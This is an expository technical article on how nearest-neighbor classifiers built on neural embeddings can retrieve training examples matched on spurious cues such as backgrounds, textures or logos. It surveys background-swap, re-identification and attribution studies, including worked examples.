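# Retrieved Training Neighbors That Share Spurious Features with the Query

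## How nearest-neighbor classifiers choose examples, and when a match is spurious

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new input by finding the stored examples most similar to it and taking their most common label. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the method in 1951. The voting rule has changed little since, but current systems measure similarity using the internal representations of large neural networks, so two photographs can count as close even if they share no pixels. The method appeals to people who want reasons along with answers because the classifier can show the examples behind a label. For instance, it might label a photograph "cow" and show five older photographs of cows. Sometimes, though, it picks those five mainly because they were also taken on a beach, rather than because they show cows.

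### Embeddings, distance and the reference set

A trained network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. To build a nearest-neighbor classifier, an engineer runs the network once over a collection of labeled training examples and stores each embedding with its label. These stored pairs are the reference set, and a new input to be classified is the query. The classifier needs no further training, and an engineer can add a class by adding its labeled embeddings to the reference set.

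Closeness between embeddings usually means one of two things. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which comes to their dot product divided by the product of their lengths; it is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus that. The choice between the two measures often matters less than it seems. Many systems first scale every embedding to length 1, as *Instruction Distillation* (2026) does when it picks example photographs for a classification task, and cosine similarity is then simply the dot product. For embeddings *a* and *b* of length 1,

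$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b),$$

so both measures put the reference examples in the same order.

The choice of network matters far more. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured the share of an image's nearest neighbors that two models have in common. Two public models shared an average of 9.1% of a chest radiograph's ten nearest neighbors. Even label-trained models that differed only in their random seed shared just 6.2% to 10.0%. Yet classifiers for 14 chest findings kept 98.7% of their original score (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy) when a linear mapping between embeddings carried them from one model to another. Two networks can apparently hold much the same diagnostic information and still place different patients next to the same query, so which cases count as most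 similar depends on the network.

### The vote, and the explanation that comes with it

Once the classifier has the *k* most similar reference examples, it lets their labels vote. In the plainest version every neighbor counts once. More often a closer neighbor counts for more, and one common rule makes the weight the inverse of the cosine distance. If neighbor *i* has similarity $s_i$ to the query and label $y_i$, then

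$$v_i = \frac{1}{1-s_i}, \qquad p(c) = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]}{\sum_i v_i},$$

where both sums run over the *k* neighbors and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if the neighbor has label *c* and 0 if it does not. The query gets the label with the largest share. A neighbor at similarity 0.9 has weight 10, and one at 0.8 has weight 5. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses this formula to label small patches of an image one by one. *Deep learning recognises antibiotic modes of action from brightfield images* weights by inverse distance too, with *k* = 150, to work out from microscope images how an unfamiliar antibiotic acts.

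In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024), Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a nearest-neighbor classifier for whole photographs. They used an unchanged DINOv2, a network that had learned from images without labels, to store embeddings of the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The system embeds a query with the same network and retrieves the stored images at the smallest cosine distance. Copying the label of the single nearest image was right for 81.1% of ImageNet's validation images, and giving several neighbors equal votes raised that to 83.2%. The paper's own rule, which gives the neighbor at rank *r* a weight of 1/(2 + *r*), reached 83.6%, as did the usual rule in the field, a softmax with temperature 0.07. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) still treats the softmax rule as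 the standard protocol. Under that rule, a neighbor's weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 0.07 of extra similarity, so small differences in similarity can change the predicted label.

The neighbors then also serve as the explanation. The vote used only these examples, so a reader who sees all *k* of them sees everything that went into it. Geirhos and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage. But seeing which examples voted doesn't explain why they were close to the query, because the embedding determines that. In one of their own illustrations, five neighbors all look sensible beside the query but have four different labels among them.

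Some systems use neighbors only to explain predictions. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), an ordinary network makes the prediction, and a separate search then finds training images to explain it. The search covers only the predicted class, so users never see a neighbor whose label contradicts the prediction, however poor the match is.

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, applied the idea to text. They ranked training sentences by Euclidean distance and presented the nearest ones as the examples responsible for a prediction, a stronger claim than that they are merely similar to the input. To test this claim, they removed the 10% of the 1,666 training examples that were most often retrieved as neighbors and retrained the network. Performance fell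 by 4.6% on average, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. The frequently retrieved examples do seem to matter to what the network learns, but the test doesn't show which of their features matters.

### What makes a neighbor spurious

The labeled concept is what the label is supposed to name, such as an animal, a tumor type, or the relation between two sentences. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the data but is not part of the labeled concept, such as grass in photos of cows. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that these features are called spurious because they are unstable, meaning they tend to change when the data come from a new source.

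Usage of the term "spurious" varies. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a proper definition is difficult. They call a feature correlated if it often occurs with a class without implying it. The feature becomes spurious when a classifier learns it as a feature of the class, and harmful when it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict that class, as when a classifier predicts "hummingbird" for an image of a bird feeder with no bird. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of error, makes the same distinctions.

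In retrieval, we can examine the ranking of training examples to find cues that the network has picked up. A spurious neighbor is a retrieved training example that is in the top *k* because it shares a spurious cue with the query. If the shared cue were removed and everything else stayed the same, the example would drop out of the top *k*. Its label may be right or wrong, which distinguishes a spurious neighbor from several other problems that can occur among retrieved examples.

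A wrong-label neighbor is one whose label differs from the query's true class. It can be close because the two classes look alike, as bison and cows do, and such neighbors are common. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) points out that on ImageNet the correct class needs only the largest total vote, so the neighbors with that label may be a minority. Other wrong-label neighbors are mislabeled, as when the network correctly matches a cow to a stored photograph of a cow that was labeled "ox". *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) notes that a larger reference set makes it more likely that a given sheep photograph resembles a wrongly labeled one. Rajani and colleagues found that the neighbors of misclassified inputs often included mislabeled examples, which makes retrieval useful for finding them.

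A near-duplicate is almost the same picture as the query, perhaps the next frame in a burst. It matches on both the animal and the beach, so its high rank doesn't show which of them produced the match. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied what networks rely on to identify individual jaguars. They first removed near-duplicates, discarding one of the pair whenever two cutouts of an animal had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

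Geirhos and colleagues improved their classifier by counting how often each stored image had contributed to a wrong decision and reducing the weight of images that did so frequently. This raised accuracy under their rank-based rule from 83.6% to 84.1%. The procedure catches mislabeled and confusing images, but it misses spurious neighbors with the right label because they contribute to correct decisions.

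### A cow on a beach

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, retell a standard example of a spurious cue. People photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on these photographs tends to mistake a cow against a yellow background for a camel. The same cue can affect how a nearest-neighbor classifier ranks training examples.

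Suppose a network's similarity score is a blend of two matches,

$$\text{similarity} = (1-w)\times\text{concept match} + w\times\text{cue match},$$

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the embedding gives to the background. The query is a cow on a beach. The reference set holds a cow on grass (concept match 0.9, cue match 0.1), a camel on a beach (0.3 and 0.9) and another cow on a beach (0.8 and 0.9). Their scores work out as follows.

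| Reference example | Score | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 − 0.8*w* | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.8 + 0.1*w* | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Camel on a beach | 0.3 + 0.6*w* | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

With no weight on the background, the grass cow ranks first, as it should, because it is the better match as a cow. The beach cow overtakes it once 0.8 + 0.1*w* exceeds 0.9 − 0.8*w*, at *w* = 1/9. The camel overtakes the grass cow once 0.3 + 0.6*w* exceeds 0.9 − 0.8*w*, at *w* = 3/7, but it stays behind the beach cow as long as *w* is below 1. A classifier that copies the single nearest label therefore predicts "cow" for every *w* below 1, even when nearly all the weight is on the background. Checking the labels would not reveal that the background determines which cow ranks first once *w* passes 1/9.

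Whether the beach cow is a spurious neighbor depends on how many neighbors the system retrieves. If *w* = 0.2 and the beach cow had the grass cow's poor cue match of 0.1, its score would fall from 0.82 to 0.66, behind the grass cow but well ahead of the camel. It would then be retrieved with *k* = 2 but not with *k* = 1, so it counts as spurious only when *k* = 1. It is awkward that the verdict changes while the picture, query and network stay the same, but this is probably unavoidable in a definition based on rank.

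The predicted label becomes wrong when enough camels are among the neighbors. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the reference set contains one beach cow, three beach camels like the one in the table, and any number of grass cows. With *k* = 3, the neighbors are the beach cow and two camels. Under the inverse-distance vote, the cow has weight 1/0.15, about 6.7, and the camels have 1/0.4 each, 5 together, so the answer is still "cow". With *k* = 4, the third camel brings their total to 7.5 and the answer becomes "camel". The network is the same and the cue determines the ranking in both cases, but the error appears only when the third camel is included in the vote.

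### Three kinds of evidence

Nobody knows *w* for a real network, and real embeddings don't split neatly into two terms. Looking at the neighbors doesn't show which feature produced the match either. If the query photo shows a cow on a beach and so do its neighbors, the match could be on beaches, cows, or low camera angles in strong light. But the neighbors can suggest a hypothesis. Rajani and colleagues saw a pattern in the retrieved sentences that made them suspect a cue, and they then checked the suspicion with LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction.

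One way to test whether a match is spurious is to change the suspected cue and retrieve again, for example by putting a cow in a meadow without altering the cow and checking whether the old neighbors stay. This test comes closest to the definition of a spurious match, which concerns what would happen if the cue were gone, and background-swapping experiments rely on it. Its weakness is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues point out that blanking out a jaguar leaves a jaguar-shaped hole that still reveals pose and framing, so they had a generative model fill the hole with plausible scenery.

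An edited picture may also be unlike anything the network has seen. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem on a large scale. The paper repeated the same retrieval task with full photographs, with only the animal visible, and with the animal's surface removed so that only the background or a bare outline remained. On photographs of Saimaa ringed seals, the DINOv3 network ranked the right individual first for 46.6% of full images, 24.4% of animal-only images and 39.1% of images without the animal's surface (chance was 0.7%). On a zebra collection, the figures were 82.1%, 81.6% and 3.2% (chance was 3.0%).

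The zebra result is very clean, but the seal result is harder to interpret. The masks were applied to both the stored images and the queries, so the 39.1% measures how much identity can be recovered from the surroundings or the outline, which is not quite the same as how much the ordinary ranking relied on them. Upadhyay and colleagues warn against reading a strong shortcut signal as a failure of the model. They also retrained a different network with cutouts mixed into its training data. Of their 34 datasets, the number they class as shortcut-driven fell from seven to four when half the training inputs were cutouts, and to three when three quarters were. So some, but not all, of the apparent dependence on background was due to the network not having been trained on cutouts.

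**Count how often neighbors share the cue, and compare with chance.** This leaves the pictures alone and can cover thousands of queries. Everything hangs on the word "chance". If *P* of the *G* reference images show a beach, a random draw of *k* includes at least one of them with probability

$$1 - \binom{G-P}{k}\Big/\binom{G}{k}.$$

With 100 beach pictures among 1,000 and *k* = 5, that is about 41%, so a single beach among five neighbors means very little.

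A subtler mistake is to draw the baseline from the whole reference set. If nine in ten reference cows stand on grass, then the neighbors of a grass cow will be on grass about nine times in ten even for a network that ignores grass, because they are cows. A fairer baseline uses other examples of the same class. Work on pathology slides uses a related count, the robustness index, which compares matches on biological class with matches on medical center. But even a clear excess over a fair baseline is only a correlation. Beach photographs also share glare, a flat horizon and quite possibly a phone camera, and the count can't be used to distinguish these features unless someone has annotated each of them.

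**Attributing the similarity score to parts of the two inputs** is meant to show how much of a score of 0.85 comes from sand matching sand and how much from hide matching hide. Unlike the other two approaches, it works on a single unmodified pair. The vote is harder to attribute than the score. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) explains that a neighbor is either in the top *k* or out of it, so the output changes in jumps and gradient-based methods get no useful gradient. The paper addresses this by rewriting the classifier as a small network with the same decision boundary. The alternative is to explain the similarity score, which varies smoothly.

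But a feature can contribute to the similarity scores without affecting the ranking. If every candidate in the reference set stood on sand, sand might account for half of every score without changing the order. Attribution also shows where a feature is but not what it is, so a highlight on the cow's flank could mean its markings, its color or the evening light on it. Neuhaus and colleagues describe earlier attempts to find spurious features with attribution methods as having had mixed success. These weaknesses have little in common with those of editing and counting, so a cue that all three methods detect is hard to dismiss.

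### When the cue is real evidence

Sand is an easy case because beaches have little to do with cows. If the query is a photograph of a sundew, a small carnivorous plant, in a peat bog, and the classifier retrieves other bog photographs, it is harder to say whether those neighbors are spurious. Sundews grow in bogs, so a botanist who sees a blurry red rosette in one will reasonably lean toward "sundew". This connection comes from the plant's ecology rather than from who took the pictures. *Habitat Classification from Ground-Level Imagery Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a habitat is often defined by its characteristic species.

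By the definition, the neighbors are spurious matches if they were retrieved because of the bog, since the label names a plant and a sundew in a pot on a windowsill is still a sundew. This seems strict, and many researchers would disagree. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to find out why each called a correlation spurious. The most common reason, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. Another 36% cited irrelevance to the task, and only 4% relied on causation, which is the basis for the term in statistics. By the most common criterion, the correlation with bogs is not spurious as long as sundews keep growing in them. Bell and Wang give a clearer example of a useful correlation without causation, in which tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so neither causes the other, but one still helps predict the other.

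The stricter reading still seems right for neighbors, because they are shown to explain the prediction. Bog photographs labeled "sundew" suggest to the reader that the plants look alike. If it is the bogs that look alike, the prediction may be sound, but the explanation is still wrong. How much damage the cue does is a separate question, and Neuhaus and colleagues propose a sensible test for it, which is to show the classifier a bog with no sundews and check whether it predicts "sundew".

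Whether a match is spurious depends on the label. If the label named the habitat, the bog would be the concept and the sundew at most a helpful sign of it. Upadhyay and colleagues had to decide a similar question for each of their datasets. They counted an animal's outline as legitimate evidence for whale flukes, which people tell apart by shape, but as a shortcut for animals that people tell apart by their markings. They based each decision on what identifies the animal in that dataset, regardless of what the model turned out to use. Settling this before considering the model's behavior seems the only honest approach.

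The sundew case remains troubling if the labeler couldn't make out the leaves in the blurry photograph and wrote "sundew" because of the bog. The label still names a plant, so the bog is still only a cue. But the labeler would have relied on that cue, so a network that matches on bogs would be reproducing the labeler's reasoning for that photograph.

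## Neighbors matched on background

The background is probably the easiest cue to test, because software can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto another. Kobs and Hotho (2022) gave an early demonstration in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*. When they showed their network a bicycle against a white studio backdrop, it retrieved only products on white backgrounds. When they digitally placed the same bicycle in front of a brick wall, it retrieved a completely different set of products, all on brick-like patterns.

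### From one bicycle to three collections

Kobs and Hotho also ran a larger test on three standard collections, because one hand-picked bicycle can't show how common the problem is. Cars196 has photographs of 196 car models, CUB200 has photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Online Products has photographs from eBay, where each class is a single product listing. They used deep metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same item close together and pictures of different items far apart. They trained networks with five loss functions, which are formulas that measure how badly a network has placed the pictures during training. They tested the networks only on car models, birds and products that were absent from training.

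To change the backgrounds, they used a separate network, U²-Net, to produce a mask of the most prominent object in each test photograph. They kept the pixels inside the mask and filled the rest from one of 100 stock photographs of colors, gradients and patterns, chosen at random. They did this to every test picture, so both the query and the stored pictures had new backgrounds. They repeated the procedure five times with new random choices.

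Their retrieval score is mean average precision at *R*, or MAP@R, where *R* is the number of other pictures in the query's class. It considers only the *R* nearest neighbors and gives more credit for correct ones near the top. For one query the score is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{neighbor } i \text{ has the right class}],$$

where *P*(*i*) is the share of the first *i* neighbors that have the right class, and MAP@R is the average over all queries. Suppose that *R* is 4 and that the neighbors at ranks 1 and 3 are correct. The score is then (1 + 2/3)/4, about 0.42. If the two correct neighbors are at ranks 3 and 4 instead, it is (1/3 + 1/2)/4, about 0.21. A perfect score requires every picture of the class to come before every other picture, so a MAP@R of 15% or 20% doesn't mean that the single nearest neighbor is usually wrong.

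The table gives the results for the contrastive loss, in percent. The last two columns are for networks trained on pictures with replaced backgrounds.

| Collection | Ordinary training, original backgrounds | Ordinary training, changed backgrounds | Replaced backgrounds in training, original | Replaced backgrounds in training, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars196 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
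| CUB200 | 20.3 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 15.5 |
| Stanford Online Products | 38.0 | 4.2 | 31.5 | 24.1 |

The choice of loss function made little difference. Across all five, the ordinary networks lost 13% to 16% of their score on cars, 36% to 40% on birds and 82% to 89% on products. Kobs and Hotho suspect that the drop was largest on products because the photographs in one listing usually share a setting.

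The design of the test probably also contributes to the size of the product result. Stanford Online Products has tens of thousands of test photographs but only a few of each product. Because the test uses only 100 backgrounds, a query shares its exact background with hundreds of pictures of other products, and usually with no other picture of its own product. The test therefore removes a helpful cue and adds a misleading one. This makes it harsh but not impossible, since the network trained on replaced backgrounds scored 24.1% on the same kind of pictures.

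Kobs and Hotho also used attribution on the original pictures. They estimated how sensitive the embedding was to each pixel and computed

$$\frac{a-f}{1-f},$$

where *a* is the share of the sensitivity that falls on the object and *f* is the share of the picture that the object fills. The result is 1 if all the sensitivity is on the object and 0 if it is spread evenly over the picture. With the contrastive loss, the average was 0.50 for cars, 0.25 for birds and 0.07 for products. That is the same order as in the swapping test, although the product scores varied a lot from picture to picture.

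### What training on replaced backgrounds costs

As a remedy, Kobs and Hotho tried replacing the background of each training picture as well, using random backgrounds from a second set of 100 photographs. They call this BGAugment. It stops the network from using the background to tell which pictures belong together. On cars, it nearly closed the performance gap between original and changed backgrounds, and with most loss functions, performance on the original pictures fell little or not at all. On birds, it recovered a good part of the lost performance.

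On products the gain was large, from 4.2% to 24.1%, but the score on original pictures fell from 38.0% to 31.5%. With another loss function, ArcFace, the score on original pictures fell from 40.5% to 22.3%. Kobs and Hotho conclude that the ordinary networks could reach their high scores only by exploiting the background, and that those scores are misleading because a shopper's photograph rarely has the same background as the one in the shop's database. This seems mostly right, but they kept the training settings that earlier work had tuned for ordinary pictures, so better settings might reduce the drop on original pictures.

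Later methods make the pasted pictures more realistic. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) takes new backgrounds from the training photographs. A detector produces two masks for each picture, one to cut out the object with little background and another to remove the object while leaving little of it in the scene. A generative model fills the hole where the object was. The method then rotates, resizes and shifts the cutouts and combines them with the emptied scenes at random. It trains ordinary classifiers, but the pictures could train an embedding in the same way.

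### Recognizing an animal with the animal removed

Wildlife researchers often need to know which individual a photograph shows, for instance to estimate how many lynx live in a forest. This task, called re-identification, suits nearest-neighbor search because the system should rank other photographs of the same individual first. But many animals keep to a few places, and a fixed camera always photographs them in front of the same trees.

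For their comparison, Upadhyay and colleagues, whose seal and zebra results appear above, made masks for about 457,000 photographs. The table shows how often, in percent, DINOv3 ranked the right individual first in five more of their datasets, without extra training on animal identities. In the last column, a flat color covers the animal.

| Dataset | Chance | Full photograph | Animal only | Animal covered |
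|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bear heads | 1.6 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 72.4 |
| Eurasian lynx | 1.9 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Spotted hyenas | 0.7 | 63.7 | 60.6 | 44.1 |
| Leopards | 1.1 | 57.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Sea turtle heads | 0.5 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 18.8 |

The network found the right lynx slightly more often with the lynx covered than with the lynx alone. For the bears, it scored high with either version. Upadhyay and colleagues call datasets of this kind overdetermined, meaning that both the animal and the shortcut point to the right individual. In such a dataset, a correct neighbor is good evidence of which bear is in the picture but very little evidence of how the network found the match.

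As with the seals, the covered pictures of humpback whale tails still show the outline, which makes one of the paper's comparisons hard to interpret. Two networks built for animal re-identification did almost equally well with full pictures, MiewID at 88.8% and MegaDescriptor at 88.2%. With the tail covered, MiewID still found the right whale 72.1% of the time and MegaDescriptor only 28.4%. MiewID could be relying on the sea and sky, or it could be better at using the tail's outline, which is legitimate evidence for identifying humpbacks.

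The filled-in scenes in the jaguar study by Rueda-Toicen and colleagues don't have this problem. Their collection has 1,895 training photographs of 31 jaguars from the Brazilian Pantanal and another 371 for testing. The researchers divided each network's retrieval score on the filled-in scenes by its score on the cutout jaguars, so a lower ratio means less reliance on the scene. The ratio ranged from 0.52 for a version of MiewID to 1.17 for I-JEPA, a general-purpose network. DINOv3 had a ratio of 0.77 or 0.82, depending on how the researchers extracted its embedding. Three networks had ratios above 1, so they matched jaguars better from empty scenery than from the coat.

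The ratio doesn't subtract the score of a random ranking, so a network that couldn't recognize jaguars from either kind of picture would still have a ratio of about 1. The eight networks that did worst on full photographs also have the eight highest ratios, all at least 0.90. Some of those high ratios probably come from poor recognition of coats rather than unusually good recognition of places.

### When the background helps

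Background can also be real evidence, as the bog was for the sundew. A lynx that has lived in one valley for years will probably be there next month too. Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024), in *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, tried to use this evidence without letting it distort the network's predictions from the animal's appearance. They worked with classifiers rather than retrieved neighbors, but the same problem arises with both.

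Their lynx collection has 6,743 camera-trap pictures of 103 animals from 81 places in the West Carpathians. They trained on pictures from before 2020 and tested on later ones. A classifier that saw only backgrounds identified the right lynx 27.1% of the time, but this fell to 3.5% at places where that lynx had not appeared in the training pictures. A classifier that used whole pictures reached 49.7% overall and 13.9% at these new places, while one that used only the animal reached 49.3% and 16.3%. Removing the background lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points overall and raised it by 2.4 points at new places, where the background was misleading.

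Picek and colleagues then put location back in as a separate term:

$$p(k) \propto \Phi_k(\text{animal}) \times \Psi_k(\text{place}),$$

where *k* is an individual, the first term comes from the animal's appearance and the second shrinks with the distance from where the system last placed that individual. Since the two terms are multiplied, the first has to be a realistic probability rather than an overconfident score, so they also changed how the network expresses uncertainty. That change alone raised accuracy on cutout animals to 52.5% overall and 19.1% at new places. Adding the camera's coordinates brought it to 60.9% and 19.6%.

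Nearly all the benefit of knowing the location came at places where the lynx was already known. When the researchers instead printed a camera name into each cutout picture, so that a single network received both kinds of evidence, overall accuracy was 52.1% and accuracy at new places fell to 11.0%. A separate location term works better and is easier to explain. A system with one could show a reader other photographs of the same coat, then report that the location made this lynx more likely. An ordinary nearest-neighbor system doesn't separate the evidence of the coat from that of the location.

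### Removing the scene can create its own error

All these experiments assume that cutting an object out of its scene leaves a fair picture of the object. Meivar and Avidan (2026) argue in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* that it doesn't, because masking replaces the surroundings with something else that also affects the embedding.

They took about 3,200 queries from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with objects in 80 categories, and searched roughly 845,000 other objects for the closest match to each. They embedded each query twice, once from the full photograph and once with everything outside the object painted gray. Both times, they averaged the network's features over the object's area only, and they did not alter the stored photographs. Any difference between the two sets of neighbors therefore had to come from pixels outside the object.

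The DINOv2 network's nearest neighbor had the right category 88.2% of the time with full photographs and 59.3% of the time with gray surroundings, so it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. DINOv2 was the most resistant of the ten networks tested, and the least resistant kept only 28%. The gray paint corrected some mistakes, but it caused between 4 and 52 new ones for each one it corrected, depending on the network. Among the new mistakes, a bench retrieved an airplane, a frisbee retrieved a cake, and a pair of scissors retrieved a cell phone.

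The likely reason is that these networks mix information from all over a picture, so their features for the bench's area also contain information about the park around it, or about the gray paint. Meivar and Avidan found that for the DINOv2 queries that went wrong, cosine similarity to the average embedding of the correct category fell from 0.65 to 0.29. Similarity to the average object on a plain background fell only from 0.40 to 0.31, ending slightly higher. Kites, which people mostly photograph against an empty sky, accounted for a third of the wrong matches.

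The loss of accuracy depended heavily on object size. With the background painted gray, the ten networks kept an average of 20% of their accuracy on the smallest third of the objects and 80% on the largest third. On another collection, Meivar and Avidan pasted objects into random real scenes, much as a background-swapping test does. This lowered accuracy for all ten networks, and for eight of them the drop was at least as large as with gray backgrounds.

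But some of the accuracy lost on COCO surely came from legitimate use of context. A small disc on a lawn with people running toward it is probably a frisbee, and the disc alone is much harder to identify. Meivar and Avidan acknowledge that their test measures how much a network depends on the surroundings, not whether the dependence is spurious, so they also tested retrieval of the same specific object, where the general type of scene should matter less. On this test, DINOv2 kept 98% of its accuracy, although the small, older DINO network kept only 20%.

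### How to read a background swap

A score may therefore fall after a background swap for several reasons. The old background may have brought the right neighbors close, the new one may attract wrong neighbors, the scene may have held real evidence about the object, or the edit itself may have disturbed the embedding. The size of the fall can't separate these causes, so the 34-point fall on product photographs shouldn't be read as the share of the original score that came from backgrounds.

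The neighbors that replaced the old ones stand in front of brick, which there would be no particular reason to expect if the edit had merely damaged the bicycle's embedding. This is good evidence that the network was matching walls, though only for one picture. By the same reasoning, the drift that Meivar and Avidan found is also a case of matching on background. A bench on gray paint retrieves an airplane in an empty sky partly because both have plain surroundings, so the airplane is a spurious neighbor. The objection is a good reason to distrust masked pictures as a neutral baseline, but it also confirms that backgrounds affect the embedding even when the system averages only over the object.

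Comparing drops within one experiment is safer than relying on the raw drops. Kobs and Hotho used the same pasting method and the same masks on all three collections, and the masks covered on average more than 90% of the hand-marked object area in each. If damage from pasting explained most of the drop on products, the drop on cars should also have been large, but it was only 13% to 16%. This argument isn't conclusive, because cars fill more of their pictures than many products do, and pasting damages small objects more easily.

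Whether the experiment edits the stored pictures also matters. Meivar and Avidan compared a gray-background query with natural photographs, which gave plain-background photographs an advantage. Upadhyay and colleagues also covered the background in the stored pictures, so every candidate was equally plain and plainness had much less effect on the ranking. This may be one reason their animal-only scores stayed close to the full-picture scores in several datasets. Editing both the query and the stored pictures is therefore better for testing whether the object alone can support a match, while editing only the query is closer to what happens when a user uploads a cutout to an ordinary database.

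Training can reduce a network's dependence on the background, apparently without the drop in performance seen on product photographs. Meivar and Avidan trained a small add-on to three of their networks so that a tightly masked picture got nearly the same embedding as a loosely masked one. On INSTRE, a collection for retrieving specific objects in cluttered scenes, this raised one network's mean average precision on unedited photographs from 35.6% to 47.5% and improved the other two. An otherwise identical add-on trained on ordinary crops and color changes made two of the three networks worse than they were without an add-on. So a network that depends less on the background can also do better on normal photographs, at least where the background doesn't reveal the answer.

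### Background reliance in CLIP

CLIP is a family of networks trained to match pictures with their captions. It can label a photograph without any reference photographs by embedding the photograph and the name of every class, then choosing the closest name. Evidence from this kind of classification shows how much the background can affect CLIP's embeddings, but not which training examples those embeddings would retrieve.

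In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. A standard CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points on the resulting 33,000 pictures. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for others.

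To test whether the background caused an error, they grouped similar patches of the picture, blocked the network's access to one group at a time and measured how far the picture's similarity to the predicted class name fell. If the patches that mattered to the prediction lay mainly outside the object, they counted the error as background-driven. By this measure, the background drove 9.1% of the model's errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 15.6% on pictures with new settings. Confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape, accounted for 46.6% of errors on ordinary ImageNet. Across the 18 CLIP-type models they compared, background-driven errors made up between 14% and 36% of the total on pictures with new settings, and were less common than confusion between similar classes in all but one model.

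Shrinking the objects raised the background-driven share to between 28% and 51%, and in most of the models it exceeded the share from confusion between similar classes. Meivar and Avidan found the same weakness for small objects in retrieval, using a different method and mostly different networks, so the weakness is probably general. Two CLIP-type networks they tested, EVA-02-CLIP and SigLIP2-L, kept only about half their retrieval accuracy when gray replaced the background.

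Counting errors misses predictions that are right because of the background. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly labels a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams, but the patches important to its prediction are mostly water. A nearest-neighbor classifier using the same embedding might well retrieve other water ouzels in streams, mainly because of the water.

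## Neighbors matched on texture, watermarks and printed text

A background takes up much of a photograph, so a reader who knows to look for it will usually notice it. A logo in one corner is easier to miss. Texture covers the object itself, so separating the object from its background doesn't remove the texture. Knowing which parts of the two pictures the network matched with each other helps a reader find these cues.

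### Tracing a similarity score to pairs of regions

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced a method for this called BiLRP. It explains a similarity score that is a dot product of two embeddings,

$$y(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x'),$$

where $\phi_m(x)$ is the *m*-th of the *h* numbers in the embedding of picture *x*. Every term multiplies a number from one picture by a number from the other. A logo therefore can't raise the score by itself, because something in the other picture has to activate the same numbers. This is why BiLRP assigns the score to pairs of regions.

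The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes one output of a network and divides it among the parts of the input that produced it. LRP works backward through the network. If unit *k* in one layer has relevance $R_k$, then unit *j* in the layer below receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit *j* and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit *k*. BiLRP does this separately for each number in each embedding, 2*h* times in total, until it reaches the pixels. It then recombines the results. The contribution of region *i* in one picture and region *i*′ in the other is

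$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im}(x)\,R_{i'm}(x').$$

Eberle and colleagues give positive connections extra weight in the lower layers, which makes the explanations less noisy. In networks with rectifier units and no bias terms, the contributions of the pairs add up exactly to the score.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one that responds mostly to lettering and one that responds to trucks. The query's embedding is (3, 2) and the stored picture's is (2, 1), so their dot product is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. LRP traces the query's 3 to its logo (2.5) and its truck (0.5), and the query's 2 entirely to the truck. In the stored picture, the 2 comes from the logo and the 1 from the truck. The two logos contribute 2.5 × 2 = 5 to the dot product, the two trucks contribute 2 × 1 = 2, and the query's truck paired with the stored logo contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.

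Such results rarely have a known correct explanation to check against, so Eberle and colleagues created one. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, and BiLRP recovered the matching pairs better than three simpler methods. On ordinary photographs, BiLRP showed that an older network, VGG-16, had matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In another pair, most of the similarity came from a small white calf at the side rather than the two large animals.

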